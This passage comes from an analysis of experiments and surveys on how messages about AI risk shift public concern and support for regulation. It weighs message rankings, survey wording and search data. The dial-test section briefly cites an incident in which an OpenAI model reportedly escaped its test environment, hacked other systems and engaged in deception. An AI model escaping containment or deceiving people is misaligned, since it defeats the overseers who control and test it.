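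In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The claims about catastrophe now seemed real to them, though they had seemed speculative in July.

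It is hard to tell how much of the change came from the incident. The two rounds took place on different dates, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanising, and admitting that the risks sound like science fiction. The firm does not report the number of participants, any scores or a client. It was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, which may have made it quick to see one.

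The dial tests also showed that conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" as a general idea, because they distrusted bureaucracy. The specific measures were themselves regulation, so they were objecting partly to the general term and the institutions it brought to mind.

### How a message can raise concern and still come last

The experiments with headlines and with the 18 messages seem to conflict on existential warnings. In the headline experiment, the warnings raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about anything else. In the experiment with 18 messages, they ranked last. A campaigner could cite the first as a reason to talk about extinction and the second as a reason not to.

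The table shows what the researchers asked about in each case.

| Text | Concern and beliefs | Support for rules | Public spending | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on benefits or harms | Clear shifts both ways | Small rise after the negative article | Not asked | Not asked |
| Headlines on existential risk | Rise for existential risk, no consistent fall for present harms | Asked, but not in the main results | Not asked | Petition, but not in the main results |
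| Texts on AI and energy | Large shifts both ways | Small rise after the negative text | Subsidies for heating and cooling systems | Stated plans to use or buy AI products |
| Doomsday packet | Worse view of AI's effect on society | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Messages about bias | Slightly better understanding | Asked, but no effect shown | Money for regulators, no effect shown | Not shown |
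| 18 short warnings | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Ranking of what would make people act |
| Dial tests | More worry after the incident, no figures | General support, no figures | Not asked | Not asked |

The headlines were compared with seeing no headline, but the 18 messages were compared only with each other. Their ranking therefore can't show whether existential warnings make people more or less likely to act. Suppose that 5 people in 100 would sign a petition without reading anything, and 20 would sign after a warning about jobs. A warning about extinction would rank below the jobs warning whether it raised the number of signatures to 10 or lowered it to 2.

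Both sets of results suggest that people are more concerned about AI's immediate harms than its existential ones. In the third headline experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. An existential warning raised concern about existential risk from a low starting point, but left it below concern about jobs or misinformation. It is therefore unsurprising that people put jobs first when asked to choose.

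The ranking is also limited because people were predicting their own behaviour. Someone may sincerely pick the message about children as the most likely to make them write to a politician, then never write. Bettors were poor at predicting how the British public would rate names for good causes, and people may be no better at predicting themselves. Conversely, someone may find a warning about extinction unpersuasive beside three other messages but keep thinking about it for weeks.

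Data published by Hoes and Gilardi could settle part of this. The two researchers asked participants whether they would support a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign one, but left the answers out of their article's main text. Comparing participants' willingness to sign after existential headlines, headlines on immediate harms and no headlines would show whether existential warnings affect that willingness and which kind of warning has the larger effect.

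In the first round of dial tests, participants supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If this holds for the wider public, campaigners who want those measures have little reason to persuade people that AI could end humanity. But people who fear catastrophe may care more about whether the measures pass.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, outrage about suicides linked to chatbots might lead to compulsory testing before release, and inspectors could later use their testing powers to look for more dangerous behaviour. They concede that the outrage could equally lead to age limits for chatbots, which would satisfy worried parents but do nothing about a system that escapes human control. The message may therefore affect both how many people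 ask for rules and which rules they ask for.

### Trade-offs in the wording of a question

A survey question can itself contain a message. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

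Both answers present safety and speed as a trade-off. Someone who thinks sensible rules would speed up AI adoption by increasing customers' trust has no answer that fits. The faster option is also extreme. A person who would accept slightly weaker rules for slightly faster progress might still reject developing AI "as quickly as possible", and would then be counted as a supporter of safety.

The phrase "AI safety and data security" also combines two subjects, so a person who has never thought about AI safety but doesn't want their medical records stolen could reasonably choose the first answer. And the question was about maintaining rules, which suggests that adequate rules already exist and that someone wants to remove them.

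These features probably all favoured safety, but the size of their effect is unknown because everyone got the same wording. The result is still meaningful, because the question stated a downside of the rules, as many polls on regulation do not, and most people accepted it. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both American leadership and the rules, even if the rules slowed development.

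Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American technological competitiveness. Given that purpose, the nonprofit might have preferred a different answer, so it is unlikely to have chosen the wording to produce this one.

A different method gives a much smaller majority for safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment that showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Combining these features at random let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

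Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. This understates the preference somewhat, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. If that was true of about half the pairs, safety proposals won roughly 62% of the time when the aims differed, which is a clear majority but much smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%.

The surveys covered different countries, and Lundgren and Tallberg found a stronger preference for safety in the United States than in India or China, so some difference between the two results is expected. Their proposals also did not ask anyone to choose between keeping rules and developing AI at top speed, and they gave people other things to consider, such as who would be in charge. Safety had about four times the effect of either of the other two features, but it no longer decided most of the answers by itself.

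### How long effects last, and support for safety research

The researchers measured opinions right after people read or heard the text. None reports asking the same people again later, so the experiments can't show whether the effects lasted. In ordinary life, people would also come across opposing articles, and earlier research on framing found that effects shrink when people see or hear competing messages.

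Internet searches give a rough idea of how quickly interest can fade. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, signed by many leading researchers and company heads. The Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect on these searches. In August 2025, news about a teenager's suicide produced a far larger rise in searches about AI and suicide, and searches for "AI regulation" rose too. Trippenbach and colleagues, who collected these figures, treat them as evidence that extinction does not hold the public's interest, but acknowledge that searches depend heavily on the news. Their data also end in September 2025, almost a year before the dial tests found that a real incident horrified people.

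People hear about AI from many sources over many months, so an effect too small to detect after one article might become large after a hundred. To test this, researchers would need to send the same people a series of articles and question them several times, including after the articles had stopped.

None of these experiments measured whether people wanted more public money for AI safety research. This is a serious gap, because concern about AI may not lead to support for research. Someone who becomes frightened of AI may want scientists to study how to make it safe, or may want companies to stop building it, which would leave less to study. The Doomsday packet lowered confidence that testing can make AI safe, which could lead readers to think either that testing needs more money or that the money would be wasted.

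The 2024 experiment with mock articles came closest to measuring support for AI safety research. Readers of the negative article agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points out of 7, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. But they also became more inclined, by 0.22 points, to think that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones. Because they wanted the problems understood but had less faith in science, they could either support or oppose research funding.

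In the experiment on energy, the positive text raised support for spending on the technology it described by much more than either text changed support for regulation. This suggests a more promising approach for researchers who want funding. Although nobody has tested it yet, describing a specific safety project and what it has achieved might raise support for spending on safety research, and might work better than a longer warning about what will happen without that research.
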